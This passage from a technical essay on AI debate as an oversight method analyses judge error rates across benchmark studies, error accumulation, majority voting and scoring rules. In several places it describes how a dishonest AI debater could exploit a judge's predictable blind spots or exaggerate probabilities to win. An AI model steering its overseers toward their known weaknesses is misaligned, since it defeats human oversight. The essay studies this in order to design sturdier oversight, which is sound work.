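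The judgements also have to be independent. Asking about one step 300 times does not give 300 independent trials, because a judge that has misunderstood the step will probably misunderstand it again. Pandit and colleagues took the majority verdict from up to 16 answers by a small model, gpt-oss-20B, and it was hardly better than a single answer. Steps from the same argument are not fully independent either. To calculate the uncertainty in their results, Yeadon and colleagues resampled their 79 questions rather than their 237 solutions, because the three solutions to each question share its difficulties.

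Good test material takes a long time to label. People with mathematical training spent more than 500 hours labeling the 1,860 proof steps. At that rate, 3,000 steps would take about 800 hours.

### Judging a step and judging a whole question

Most debate experiments report how often the judge picks the right answer to a whole question. That rate can't be converted into e, because a judge who guesses between two answers is right half the time, and some judges knew the answer before the debate began.

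An argument can also contain a false step and still reach a correct answer. Yeadon and colleagues collected solutions by three AI models to difficult physics questions, and physicists and other AI models looked for the first false step in each. Of the 154 solutions with a correct final answer, 24 contained an error. Most of these errors were harmless, and the argument for the answer depended on one in only two cases. In mathematics, *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) found that the reasoning behind 66 of 996 correct answers received low scores.

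Even when a judge looks for errors, its accuracy on whole solutions differs from its accuracy on steps, because one flagged step is enough to reject a solution. In the test by Pandit and colleagues, GPT-5 rejected 94% of the flawed proofs but caught only 79% of the bad steps. It also rejected 14% of the flawless proofs but only 6% of the good steps.

A tester should also withhold the official answer from the judge. Yeadon and colleagues had eight models look for errors in the physics solutions, with and without the official answer. With it, the models detected an error in a further 30% of the solutions with a wrong conclusion, but they got no better at detecting errors in solutions with a right one. This suggests that they were mostly comparing answers. The researchers then told seven of the models that a solution's wrong answer was correct. Fable 5 had flagged 83% of these solutions when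 given no answer, but now flagged 19%. A judge in a real debate has no official answer, so a test that supplies one will underestimate e.

### Experts checking law, surgery and Lojban

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence from outside mathematics. One of its five datasets contains 452 arguments that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language with a strictly defined grammar. Each question had two possible answers, and the models argued for both.

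Experts then checked each sentence of the arguments, marked any that were illogical, untrue, misleading or otherwise seriously wrong, and explained the problem. Two experts read each argument about surgery or Lojban, and three lawyers read each legal one. A sentence counted as flawed if at least two experts objected to it, correct if none did, and ambiguous if only one did. The researchers excluded the ambiguous sentences, 890 of the 4,843, when they tested judges.

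Other experts and five AI models then judged some of the remaining sentences. The table gives the human results and those of the most accurate model in each field. The models judged many more sentences about surgery and Lojban than the people did.

| Field | Judge | Bad sentences accepted | Good sentences rejected | All verdicts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | One lawyer per sentence | 18% | 4% | 11% |
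| Law | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14% | 8% | 11% |
| Lojban | One expert per sentence | 13% | 1% | 8% |
| Lojban | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8% | 30% | 16% |
| Surgery | Majority of three clinicians | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| Surgery | o3-mini | 15% | 6% | 9% |

Some of the human samples are small. The clinicians saw only 39 bad sentences, so each one they missed adds 2.6 percentage points to their rate of wrong acceptances. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones would probably do better.

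The figures are also too low for complete arguments, because they leave out the ambiguous sentences. We can calculate a minimum error rate for complete arguments from how often the two original experts disagreed, which was on 20% of the surgery sentences and 16% of the Lojban ones. If every sentence has one right label, one expert was wrong each time they disagreed. Their average error rate was therefore at least 10% for surgery and 8% for Lojban, and higher if they sometimes made the same mistake.

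People do much better when they can test their answers. In another of the datasets, programmers decided whether short programs solved a stated problem, and they had to support each verdict with test inputs. A second programmer's verdicts on 633 programs were wrong 1.6% of the time. The error rate was higher, at 8%, for judging written arguments about whether the programs worked.

A judge can also reject a bad step for the wrong reason. The lawyers in the table rejected 82% of the flawed legal sentences, but their explanations matched the original experts' in only 59% of cases, according to an AI model that compared them. This matters less in a debate, because the opponent is supposed to explain the flaw and the judge only has to recognise it.

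### Finding the first wrong step

Many benchmarks test only whether the judge finds the first wrong step in a solution. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning in science and logic, explains that this is because it is hard to tell whether a step that uses an earlier false result is itself flawed. Pandit and colleagues labelled every step and counted any step based on an earlier mistake as wrong. In a debate, the judge would normally take the undisputed steps as given and decide only whether the disputed one follows. The judge would therefore be right to accept some of the steps they counted as wrong, so their error rates do not carry over exactly to a debate.

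People often disagree about where an argument goes wrong, even in physics. Before their main study, Yeadon and colleagues had six annotators mark 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on exactly where the first error was. They came within one step of each other 64% of the time. They disagreed most about how to treat an approach that a solution tries and then abandons. The researchers decided not to count an unsuccessful approach as an error, but to count any false statement made within it.

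In the main study, physicists and a panel of AI models labelled the solutions separately. When both found an error, they chose the same step 51% of the time, compared with the 15% expected from choosing at random. The lead author then settled the disagreements without knowing which group had proposed which label.

The next table shows how well some of the stronger and weaker models performed without the official answers. The first four rows cover single steps, and the last four cover whether a whole solution contains an error.

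| Model | What it judged | Bad ones accepted | Good ones rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Steps of competition proofs | 21% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Steps of competition proofs | 21% | 12% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Steps of competition proofs | 38% | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Steps of competition proofs | 90% | 2% |
| Fable 5 | Physics solutions | 27% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Physics solutions | 23% | 18% |
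| Kimi K3 | Physics solutions | 61% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Physics solutions | 3% | 92% |

Most of the models wrongly accepted far more items than they wrongly rejected. DeepSeek V4 Flash did the opposite because it found fault with almost everything. GPT-5, the best judge of proof steps, was wrong on about 12% of them overall.

Fable 5 rejected about five of the 130 sound physics solutions. If those solutions had about ten steps each, as the flawed ones typically did, it wrongly rejected about 0.4% of good steps. But it missed the error in more than a quarter of the 107 flawed solutions. Identifying the exact step was harder. On average, the eight models both noticed an error and located it correctly in 26% of the flawed solutions.

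Research mathematics is harder to judge. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 papers containing 109 errors that the papers' authors later corrected. GPT-5.4 mini missed roughly 40% of these errors, even after eight attempts at each paper. It also reported several problems per paper that matched none of the known errors, though some of these problems may have been real.

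In a second test, Barkallah and colleagues used 16 AI-written proofs in which expert referees had found 24 errors. GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors when it read each proof as a whole. It found 66% when a model first rewrote the proof as separate parts, each with its own assumptions and conclusion, and then checked the parts one at a time. Repeated checks raised this to 71%, so even the best version missed more than a quarter of the errors. These results suggest that splitting an argument can help a judge, at least when each part includes everything it relies on.

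### Accuracy after a whole debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises early debate experiments, which mostly used reading-comprehension questions. Short debates in 2022 did not help judges. In experiments in 2023 and 2024, debate helped when the debaters could quote a text that the judge could not see. When judges had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judges answer directly.

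In new experiments, Carro and colleagues tested judges on ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life. Judges chose between a true statement and a false one, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges began with a false belief about the general subject. They ran five experiments with 507 people in total, and more than 40 experiments with AI judges.

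Debate raised people's accuracy from 41% (38 of 92 people) to 58% (53 of 92). When a single AI adviser argued for one of the answers instead, accuracy went from 51% to 49%. The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but the final accuracy is still not clearly better than tossing a coin.

Combining several people's verdicts helped. When Carro and colleagues weighted each person's vote by their confidence, groups were right 46% of the time before the debate and 65% after it. Discussion among the judges after the debate brought no further improvement. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were more reliable, and were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the sample.

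The results for AI judges were mixed. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. The stronger models already knew most of the answers, so debate had less room to help them than to help people, though it could still mislead them.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested a different arrangement on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposes a solution, a second copy of it (the critic) writes a response agreeing or disagreeing, with reasons, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. The judge's verdicts were better with the critic than with the proposer alone in three of five pairings of models. In those three, wrong acceptances fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while wrong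 rejections stayed about the same.

In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge did less checking of its own. One of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, verified the solution in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Further exchanges between the proposer and the critic made no difference in any pairing, so nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement.

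None of these experiments measured e. The judges read entire debates or solutions, and a wrong verdict could be due to a weak debater or a weak judge. The experiments do suggest that a judge with a good critic may have a lower error rate than the step-level tests indicate, since in most of those tests nobody pointed out the flaw.

### What the tests leave out

Researchers test judges on questions with known answers, but people would use debate for questions that nobody can yet answer. Testers also tend to remove the items on which experts disagree. Recchia and colleagues left out ambiguous sentences, and Barkallah and colleagues kept only solutions on which all the referees agreed. In a debate, the judge sees only the steps that the debaters still dispute, and these are probably more like the items that testers remove.

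The debaters also choose which steps the judge sees. A judge may be right about 99% of randomly chosen steps and still be misled by a debater who knows which kinds of steps it gets wrong. Testing the judge on random steps would hardly reveal this weakness, because those kinds of steps may be rare.

Annotators and answer keys also contain errors. Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 physics questions from a well-known benchmark and concluded that 16 of the official answers were incorrect or physically impossible. For 97 of the 319 difficult medical questions used by Recchia and colleagues, neither of two clinicians chose the official answer. If an answer key is wrong 1% of the time, a perfect judge will appear to be wrong 1% of the time. A tester who wants to show that e is below 0.1% therefore needs a key with an error rate even lower than 0.1%, and none of these datasets is close to that accurate.

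Most of the step-level evidence comes from mathematics and physics. Law and surgery are the closest these studies come to fuzzy subjects, but those questions came from an exam guide and a textbook and had official answers. None of the studies asked judges to decide whether a benefit outweighed its drawbacks or whether a policy was fair.

### The range the evidence supports

For crisp steps, e runs from about 2% to 12%. The low end comes from programmers who could test what they were judging, and the high end from GPT-5 on competition proofs. Newer models may well have an error rate below 12%, but they still seem to accept many bad steps, since even good judges missed between a quarter and two fifths of the known errors in the 2026 tests on physics and research mathematics. In the coffee argument, A2 is closer to the programmers' task, since the judge can look up what a trial measured.

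For steps that call for professional judgement, e is about 8% to 11% where other experts agree on the answer. Where they disagree, there is no accepted answer to measure against. Ought's film reviews don't provide one either, because the researchers knew which overall claims were true but had no independent answers for individual steps.

These studies give no estimate of e for value judgements such as C1. Assuming 10% for C1 because lawyers got 11% of legal sentences wrong would be a guess. The university could at least measure how often its judges contradict themselves on reworded questions, which would set a minimum for e.

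No study here found an overall error rate below 1%, which is roughly the level that Barnes and Christiano's physics arguments often required.

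## Adding up the errors over the whole argument

Even a 1% error rate may be too high, depending on how many steps the judge has to judge and how the argument combines the verdicts.

In a full check, the judge rules on every leaf. It gets the first step right with probability 1 − e. If its errors are independent, so that a mistake on one step makes a mistake on another neither more nor less likely, it gets the first two right with probability (1 − e)². It gets all N right with probability

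(1 − e)ᴺ.

| Steps | e = 10% | e = 1% | e = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.004% | 37% |

The 37% appears twice because, when e is small, the chance of making no mistakes depends almost entirely on N × e, the expected number of mistakes. When that number is one, the judge makes no mistakes 37% of the time. For the judge to make none 95% of the time, the expected number must be at most about 0.05, so for an argument of 100 steps, e must be at most about 0.05%. The programmers who could test their answers had an error rate about thirty times that.

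Errors add up even in short arguments. If e is 10%, roughly the error rate lawyers and clinicians had, a judge would get all nine leaves of the coffee tree right only 39% of the time.

### Errors that come in clusters

A tired judge may make several mistakes in one afternoon, so independence is a strong assumption. We can still set limits without it. If e₁, …, e_N are the error rates on the individual steps, then

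largest eᵢ ≤ P(at least one mistake) ≤ e₁ + … + e_N.

The chance of at least one mistake can't be smaller than the chance of a mistake on the step where one is most likely, which gives the lower limit. The sum of the chances for each step gives the upper limit, because it counts every case with a mistake at least once and cases with several mistakes more than once.

In a 100-step argument where the judge's error rate e is 0.1% on each step, the chance of at least one mistake depends on how the errors are spread across arguments. If the judge gets every step wrong in one argument out of a thousand and makes no mistakes in the others, the chance is at its lower limit, 0.1%. If it makes exactly one mistake in one argument out of ten and none in the others, the chance is at its upper limit, 10%. If errors are independent, the chance is 9.5%, so assuming independence is hardly optimistic here.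 With an e of 1%, the limits are 1% and 100%, and the chance under independence is 63%.

### Adams's theorem

The same sum limits the doubt that can build up in a valid argument. The philosopher Ernest Adams defined the uncertainty of a statement as the probability that it is false. His theorem is that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion can't exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), Patrick Suppes first proved it in 1966.

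In a valid argument, the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false. The chance that at least one premise is false is at most the sum of each premise's chance of being false, so the chance that the conclusion is false is also at most that sum.

With the theorem, we can work out how sure to be of a claim once the judge has accepted every step, which we can't do from e alone. The answer depends on the probability that an accepted step is false. In the tests on legal arguments, lawyers accepted 18% of bad sentences and rejected 4% of good ones. If a tenth of the steps in an argument are bad, a judge with these error rates wrongly accepts 1.8% of all steps and rightly accepts 86.4%, so about 2% of accepted steps are false. Suppose a coffee tree has nine leaves and valid splits. If each leaf still has about a 2% chance of being false once the judge has accepted all nine, the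 uncertainty of the main claim is at most about 18%.

The theorem requires valid splits. As it stands, claim A doesn't follow from its three leaves, and being certain of all three wouldn't change that.

Adams and Levine add in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* (1975) that the conclusion's uncertainty can equal the sum of the premises' uncertainties if the premises are consistent and the argument needs all of them. An argument with 50 essential premises, each 2% uncertain, may therefore have a conclusion with probability zero. In the lottery paradox, for example, each of 1,000 tickets has a 99.9% chance of losing, but exactly one wins, so the conclusion that all of them will lose is certainly false.

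### Good claims rejected, bad claims accepted

The figure (1 − e)ᴺ is the chance that every verdict is right. The conclusion can be right even when some verdicts are wrong. Under the "all must hold" rule, this happens much more often for false claims than for true ones.

Suppose a judge checks a 100-step argument and accepts its claim only if every step passes. The judge is independently wrong on 1% of good steps and 1% of bad ones. If every step is true, the judge accepts the claim only 37% of the time. If one step is false, the judge accepts the claim 0.4% of the time, because it has to accept the false step as well as the other 99. Checking every step of a long argument therefore rejects many true claims but rarely accepts a false one.

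In Ought's film-review experiments, judges with the full tree rejected most of the true claims and nearly all of the false ones. If the wrong rejections were independent, judges would reject that many true claims by rejecting about 19% of good steps.

### Accumulation and selection

Errors don't add up this way in a debate, because the judge rules on only one leaf. If the debaters argue well and can't foresee the judge's mistakes, the chance of a wrong ruling is e, however many leaves the tree has.

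But a debater may know what the judge gets wrong. There are 172 primes up to 1,024. Suppose a dishonest debater claims there are 173, and the judge, judging by eye, believes that 91 is prime (it is 7 × 13). At every split, the debater counts the extra prime in the half that contains 91. The honest opponent has to dispute that half because its count is the false one. After ten splits, only the number 91 is left, and the judge rules for the dishonest debater. The judge is wrong about one number in 1,024, an error rate just under 0.1%, but decides this debate wrongly every time.

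A judge with a low error rate can still reach a wrong result in two ways. The first is accumulation, where the judge rules on many steps and the chance of a mistake grows with the number it judges. The second is selection, where the judge rules on only one step, but a debater chooses that step, so the risk grows with the number of steps the debater can choose from.

If a judge misjudges each of 1,024 leaves with probability 0.1%, independently, the chance that at least one misjudged leaf exists is

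1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 64%.

A full check of the same leaves also has a 64% chance of containing a mistake, so reading one leaf is no safer than reading all of them if the debater can predict the judge's mistakes perfectly. It can be less safe, because a dishonest debater also chooses how to break up the claim. With ten alternative trees of this size to choose from, the debater would almost certainly find a leaf that the judge would get wrong in its favor.

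A debater can exploit only the judging mistakes it can predict. If the judge errs at random each time it reads a question, the debater has no bad leaf to steer towards. But the debater doesn't need to know exactly which leaves the judge gets wrong. Suppose 1% of leaves involve a confusing kind of statistic, and the judge is wrong about 10% of those and no others. Its average error rate is 0.1%. A debater who knows only that the judge struggles with such statistics can raise the rate to 10% by steering the argument towards them.

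No one has to plan this. Training rewards whatever wins, so a debater can drift towards the judge's weak spots without representing them as weaknesses. Bowkis and colleagues expect that when AI agents do alignment research, optimisation pressure will similarly concentrate the agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* points out that once debaters have learned to play well, almost all the questions that reach the judge could come from the small fraction of ordinary questions that people get wrong. Testers can at least record the questions that trained debaters put to the judge, but they would still need to know the right answers.

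### How little a judge has to read

The protocol in which the judge checks a single gate of a circuit comes from *Debate is efficient with your time*, where Brown-Cohen and colleagues study more broadly how much a judge must read. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must inspect to decide a question correctly, given an honest debater who plays well.

They proved that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input, can decide exactly the questions in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a limited amount of extra information for each input length. By their estimate, the judge reads around 20 bits for an input of a million bits. An input of a billion bits would require around 30.

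The judge can't read much less. If the answer can depend on all n bits of the input, a judge that must always be right has to read at least log₂ n bits. Even a judge that picks its bits at random and may be wrong a third of the time has to read at least log₂ n − 3 bits.

Because the judge reads so little, errors barely accumulate. For a circuit of a million gates, a judge who misreads each of the 23 bits with probability 0.1% makes a mistake at most 2.3% of the time. A debater can still select which of the million gates the judge checks, because 20 of those bits are the address of the disputed gate. This does no harm in the theory, where the judge compares the gate with a fixed logic table and is never wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debates that rely on human judgement among their open problems.

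### Checking without an opponent

In the model of Zhang and colleagues, a person questions a single AI system, with no opponent to point out the flaws. The person accepts the claim once enough checks have passed and rejects it if one fails.

The model has separate limits for two ways in which a false claim can slip through. A check may miss the flaw even when the person does everything right. Let q be the highest probability of that. The person may also carry out the check wrongly. Let c be the lowest probability that they carry it out correctly. In the worst case, a botched check always passes, so a false claim passes one check with probability at most

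1 − c(1 − q).

Multiplying this over all the checks gives a limit on the chance of accepting a false claim. A true claim survives a check if the system answers adequately, which has probability at least a, and the person then carries out the check correctly, which has probability at least c. A true claim is therefore accepted after n checks with probability at least (a·c)ⁿ. Neither formula requires the checks to be independent, because the limits for each check have to hold whatever happened earlier in the conversation. Each added check lowers both numbers, since it lets fewer false claims through but also gives true claims another chance to fail.

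One example is a conference schedule that an AI system says has no clashes. The schedule has to meet 100 requirements, and the organiser checks one at random in each round. If there is a single clash, a random check has a 1% chance of finding it, or 0.9% if the organiser carries out 90% of checks correctly. At 0.9%, the schedule must pass 332 checks to bring the chance of accepting a bad one below 5%. If the organiser draws at random in only a fifth of the rounds and follows up suspicious answers in the rest, it must pass 1,663 rounds, because the model does not count the follow-up questions towards finding a clash. After that many rounds, the guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule is practically zero.

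An honest opponent who knew about the clash would name it, and the organiser would confirm it in one check with probability 90%. The organiser needs the 332 random checks only because nobody points out the flaw.

Making each check stronger can reduce the total error. To verify a matrix multiplication, a person can multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results, which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues tested no people, but under the human error rates they assume, five such checks accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a right one at least 91% of the time, meeting their targets of 5% and 90%. Using four checks misses the first target, and using six misses the second. Multiplying the matrices directly also misses the first, at 6.2%, because a long calculation gives the person more chances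 to make a mistake.

### Asking more than once

The simplest way to lower e is to get several judgements of each step and take the majority. Suppose e is 10% and 11 people judge a step independently. The majority is wrong only if at least six people are wrong. The chance that exactly k are wrong is C(11, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹¹⁻ᵏ, where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 11. Adding this up for k from 6 to 11 gives a 0.03% chance that the majority is wrong.

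| Judgements per step | Majority wrong on a step | All 100 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 6% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 42% |
| 7 | 0.27% | 76% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 91% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 97% |

Eleven judgements per step are therefore enough for 95% success over 100 steps, at a cost of 1,100 judgements instead of 100.

Longer arguments need only slightly larger panels. At the same e, 15 judgements per step are enough for 1,000 steps and 19 for 10,000. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves that, in a chain of calls to a language model, the number of votes that is enough for each step grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. It also grows with 1/γ², where γ is the right answer's lead over the most popular wrong one. Raising e from 10% to 40% cuts that lead from 80 percentage points to 20, so the formula gives sixteen times as many votes. If most judges get a step wrong,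 asking more of them makes a wrong verdict more likely.

A panel also protects a debate, and with less work, because it only has to judge one leaf. Suppose each person has fixed blind spots on 10% of 1,024 leaves, independently of the others. Against one judge, a dishonest debater can choose from about 100 leaves that the judge gets wrong. Against a panel, it needs a leaf that most members get wrong. The chance that such a leaf exists is 26% with 11 members, 3.4% with 15 and 0.4% with 19.

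All of this depends on the judgements being independent. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models votes that share a failure rate, which can differ between questions. If all the judges make the same mistake on one step in fifty, the majority's error rate never falls below 2%, however many judges vote, and a 100-step argument is judged without a mistake at most 13% of the time.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

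John von Neumann faced the same problem with hardware. In his 1952 lectures, published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics*, he asked how a machine could compute reliably when each of its parts sometimes fails. One part he used, the majority organ, has three inputs and returns the value that at least two of them carry.

Let η be the chance that each input is wrong, independently, and ε the chance that the organ itself fails and returns the opposite value. The output is then wrong with probability

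ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If ε is 1% and the inputs are wrong 5% of the time, the output is wrong 1.7% of the time. Feeding three such outputs into another majority organ lowers the error rate to 1.1%. With more layers, it soon settles at 1.03% and stays there, however many follow. If ε is above one sixth, the organs fail too often to preserve the signal, and the error rate drifts to 50%.

A single output can't be more reliable than the last component that produced it. Von Neumann got around this limit by carrying each signal on a bundle of many lines and reading the bundle as a whole. Leverentz and Thomas (2018), in *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms*, summarize his result as showing that enough redundancy can drive the probability of error to zero. A panel of judges has an advantage because a computer can count their votes practically without error.

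The votes have to take place during the computation. Gács (1986) points out that information stored in such a machine decays unless something actively maintains it, and *Cognitive Cells* (2026), a paper on populations of small language models, stresses that von Neumann alternated computing with majority votes. The same holds for arguments. Suppose a true claim has an argument of 100 steps, and each judge wrongly rejects 10% of good steps. If 11 judges each check the whole argument and vote only on the conclusion, almost every judge will reject at least one step, so the claim will be voted down. If they instead vote on every step, which takes the same 1,100 judgements, the claim passes 97% of the time.

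Paul Christiano applied the idea to AI systems in 2016 under the name reliability amplification. He wanted to build a more capable system from many calls to a weaker one, but if each of ten calls goes wrong 1% of the time, the result can be wrong up to 10% of the time. He suggested that three copies of the system discuss a decision, each propose an action, and then vote on which proposals to approve. If two sound copies can always recognise each other's good proposals, a failure rate of ε falls to the order of ε².

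Christiano gave several reasons why this is harder than repeating a calculation. A calculation has one right answer, on which all the sound copies agree, while a decision may have many. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, each copy picks at random, and the copies can't recognise good answers, no vote can bring the failure rate below 1%. A bad copy that is much cleverer than the others may also persuade them to agree with it. Discussing proposals also takes time away from thinking about the decision.

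Yes-or-no verdicts avoid the first of these problems because all the judges who are right give the same answer. The problem returns when the panel has to estimate how much sleep a better mark is worth, or rewrite an unclear step.

### Do real arguments decay like this?

People reason through long arguments all the time without being wrong about nearly everything, because some errors cancel out, others don't matter, and important conclusions usually have more than one support. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about chains of AI agents in which each works on the previous one's output. It derives a failure rate of 1 − (1 − V)ᵈ for d agents that each fail with probability V. It calls this a coarse upper bound for independent errors that cascade, because later agents can partly compensate for earlier mistakes.

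Of the 107 flawed physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues examined, 83 had a wrong final answer. Another 22 reached the right answer by an argument that did not depend on the error, so errors were mostly harmless in the solutions with a correct final answer.

How much a judging error matters depends on the rule for combining the verdicts on individual steps. The next table compares two rules for a nine-step argument, assuming the judge has an independent 10% chance of being wrong on each step. Each cell gives the right answer under that rule and how often the judge's verdicts lead to it.

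| Steps that are really true | "All must hold" | "Most must hold" |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 9 | accept, 39% | accept, 99.9% |
| 8 of 9 | reject, 96% | accept, 99.5% |
| 5 of 9 | reject, 99.99% | accept, 71% |

Under "most must hold", a few wrong verdicts make no difference unless the number of steps that actually hold is close to the threshold. Under "all must hold", any wrong rejection causes the judge to reject a true claim. Under "at least one must hold", the judge rejects a true claim only if it rejects every good step, but a single wrong acceptance makes it accept a false one.

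Redundant premises help even when their errors aren't independent, but much less than when they are. Adams and Levine showed that if a conclusion follows from any two of three premises, each with uncertainty ε, its own uncertainty is at most 1.5ε. For ε = 2%, that bound is 3%, compared with an uncertainty of about 0.1% if the errors are independent.

They also imagine a telephone survey in which 1,000 people say they are Democrats, and each report has a 2% chance of being false. The probability that all 1,000 are Democrats could be zero. The probability that more than 900 are Democrats is at least 80%, however the errors are related, and would be almost 100% if the errors were independent. Most of our confidence in such a conclusion comes from assuming that the errors don't occur together.

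Adams and Levine's general formula multiplies each premise's uncertainty by a weight. The weight is 1 divided by the size of the smallest group of premises that includes this one and whose removal would break the argument. Suppose claim B, that a subsidy would raise caffeine intake, depends on one premise about supply, with an uncertainty of 10%, and on either of two studies of students' buying habits, each with an uncertainty of 20%. The supply premise has weight 1 and each study has weight ½, so the uncertainty of B is at most 10% + 10% + 10% = 30%. Adding the three uncertainties without weights would give 50%. A premise that the argument doesn't depend on has weight 0, so its uncertainty adds nothing to the total.

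The rule has to fit the claim, so a designer can't choose it only for how much error it tolerates. "Most must hold" may suit nine separate trials of caffeine, but it doesn't suit the top of the coffee tree, because if the subsidy doesn't raise students' caffeine intake, the argument fails even if caffeine helps learning and the benefit would be worth the cost. Li and colleagues restrict their debate protocol to problems with sufficiently stable decompositions, in which small errors in the steps don't grow on the way up. A claim that needs a thousand separate things to be true has no such decomposition unless each has independent support.

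## Giving steps probabilities instead of verdicts

Suppose each of the nine leaves of the coffee tree is 90% likely to be true. If a judge must answer yes or no, yes is the best answer for each leaf, but it leaves out the 10% doubt. With nine yeses, the judge accepts the subsidy under "all must hold". If the leaves are independent, the chance that all nine hold is only 0.9⁹, or 39%.

If the debaters state probabilities instead of verdicts, the doubts stay visible. But a single outcome no longer shows who was right. If a debater gives a step a 90% chance of being true and it turns out to be false, the debater may have misjudged it, or the one-in-ten chance may have come up.

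### Why the better answer can't simply win

Barnes and Christiano describe how an overconfident debater can usually win if the judge just picks the better answer. In their example, a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. The dishonest debater's number is closer whenever the claim turns out to be true, so the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time.

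Debaters trained to win as often as possible will therefore learn to exaggerate. A debater who says 98.1% would beat the honest debater as often as one who says 99.99%. But an opponent could then say 98.2%, and neither has a reason to stop short of 100%.

A small exaggeration of each step's probability matters in a long argument. If 100 independent steps must all hold and each is 98% likely, the conclusion has a 13% chance of being true. At 99.99% per step, it would have a 99% chance.

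### A score in place of a win

Barnes and Christiano's repair is a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a debater earns the most on average by stating the probability it really believes. They use the logarithmic rule. A debater who said q scores ln q if the claim is true and ln(1 − q) if it is false. Scores are never positive, and the best possible score is zero. If the debater believes that the claim has probability p, it expects to score

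p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

This is highest where p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), which means q = p. Any other number lowers the expected score.

| | Score if the claim is true (98%) | Score if it is false (2%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest debater, says 98% | −0.020 | −3.91 | −0.098 |
| Dishonest debater, says 99.99% | −0.0001 | −9.21 | −0.184 |
| Honest debater's lead | −0.020 | +5.30 | +0.086 |

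In 100 such debates, the honest debater typically falls behind by 0.02 in each of 98 and gains 5.3 in each of the other two, so it finishes about 8.6 ahead. When the honest debater's probability is correct, its average lead per debate is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) distance between the two stated probabilities. Barnes and Christiano informally describe this distance as the amount of evidence for one debater over the other.

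Training has to use the scores themselves, because if the higher scorer simply won each debate, the dishonest debater would again win 98% of the time. Training also has to include many debates, because the penalty for exaggerating is rare. In a batch of 50 such claims, there is a 36% chance that all 50 are true and the exaggerator comes out ahead.

Someone still has to decide whether the claim was true. In a debate the judge decides, so a debater scores best by predicting the judge's verdict. Suppose the judge errs as often as the lawyers, who rejected 4% of good sentences and accepted 18% of bad ones. The debater then scores best by stating 94% for a claim that is 98% likely to be true, and 20% for a claim that is 2% likely. The scoring rule removes the reward for exaggeration, but the judge's errors still distort the probabilities that debaters state.

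A judge also needs to be very sure of a step to choose between two high probabilities. In Barnes and Christiano's partly worked-out honest arguments about physics, the largest disagreement over a leaf was between about 100% and 96%. If the honest debater says 99.9% and the opponent says 96%, a judge should expect the honest debater to score higher only if they are at least 98.9% confident in the step. That is close to the 99% confidence that Barnes and Christiano thought was too much to ask.

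### Steps that depend on each other

Even accurate probabilities can mislead when the debater gives them one step at a time. Barnes and Christiano imagine a dishonest debater who argues that two claims, A and B, are both true and that together they refute the honest answer. The honest debater is confident of its answer for other reasons, so it knows that A and B can't both be true, but it can't tell which is false.

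Suppose exactly one of two steps, A and B, is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Then 50% is the right probability for each step. But multiplying the two probabilities gives a 25% chance that both steps are true, even though they can't both be true.

Under Barnes and Christiano's rule, each estimate assumes that the earlier steps from the same argument are true. The honest debater says that A is 50% likely, and that B is 0% likely if A is true. The product is now zero, as it should be. The debater can also score better under the logarithmic rule. Whichever step is false, two separate estimates of 50% give the actual outcome a probability of 25%, for a score of −1.39. A debater who also says that B is certain if A is false gives the actual outcome a probability of 50%, for a score of −0.69.

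The same thing can happen in the coffee argument. Suppose there is a 50% chance that students buy more coffee at half price (B1). The campus cafés will certainly cope if students don't buy more, and have a 60% chance of coping if they do, so B3 is 80% likely overall. Multiplying 50% by 80% gives 40%, but the chance that B1 and B3 are both true is 50% × 60%, or 30%.

A designer has to write the condition into the question: "Assuming that students buy more coffee, can the cafés meet the demand?" Otherwise a judge who sees only B3 will answer a different question. If students don't buy more coffee, there is no outcome to score the estimate against.

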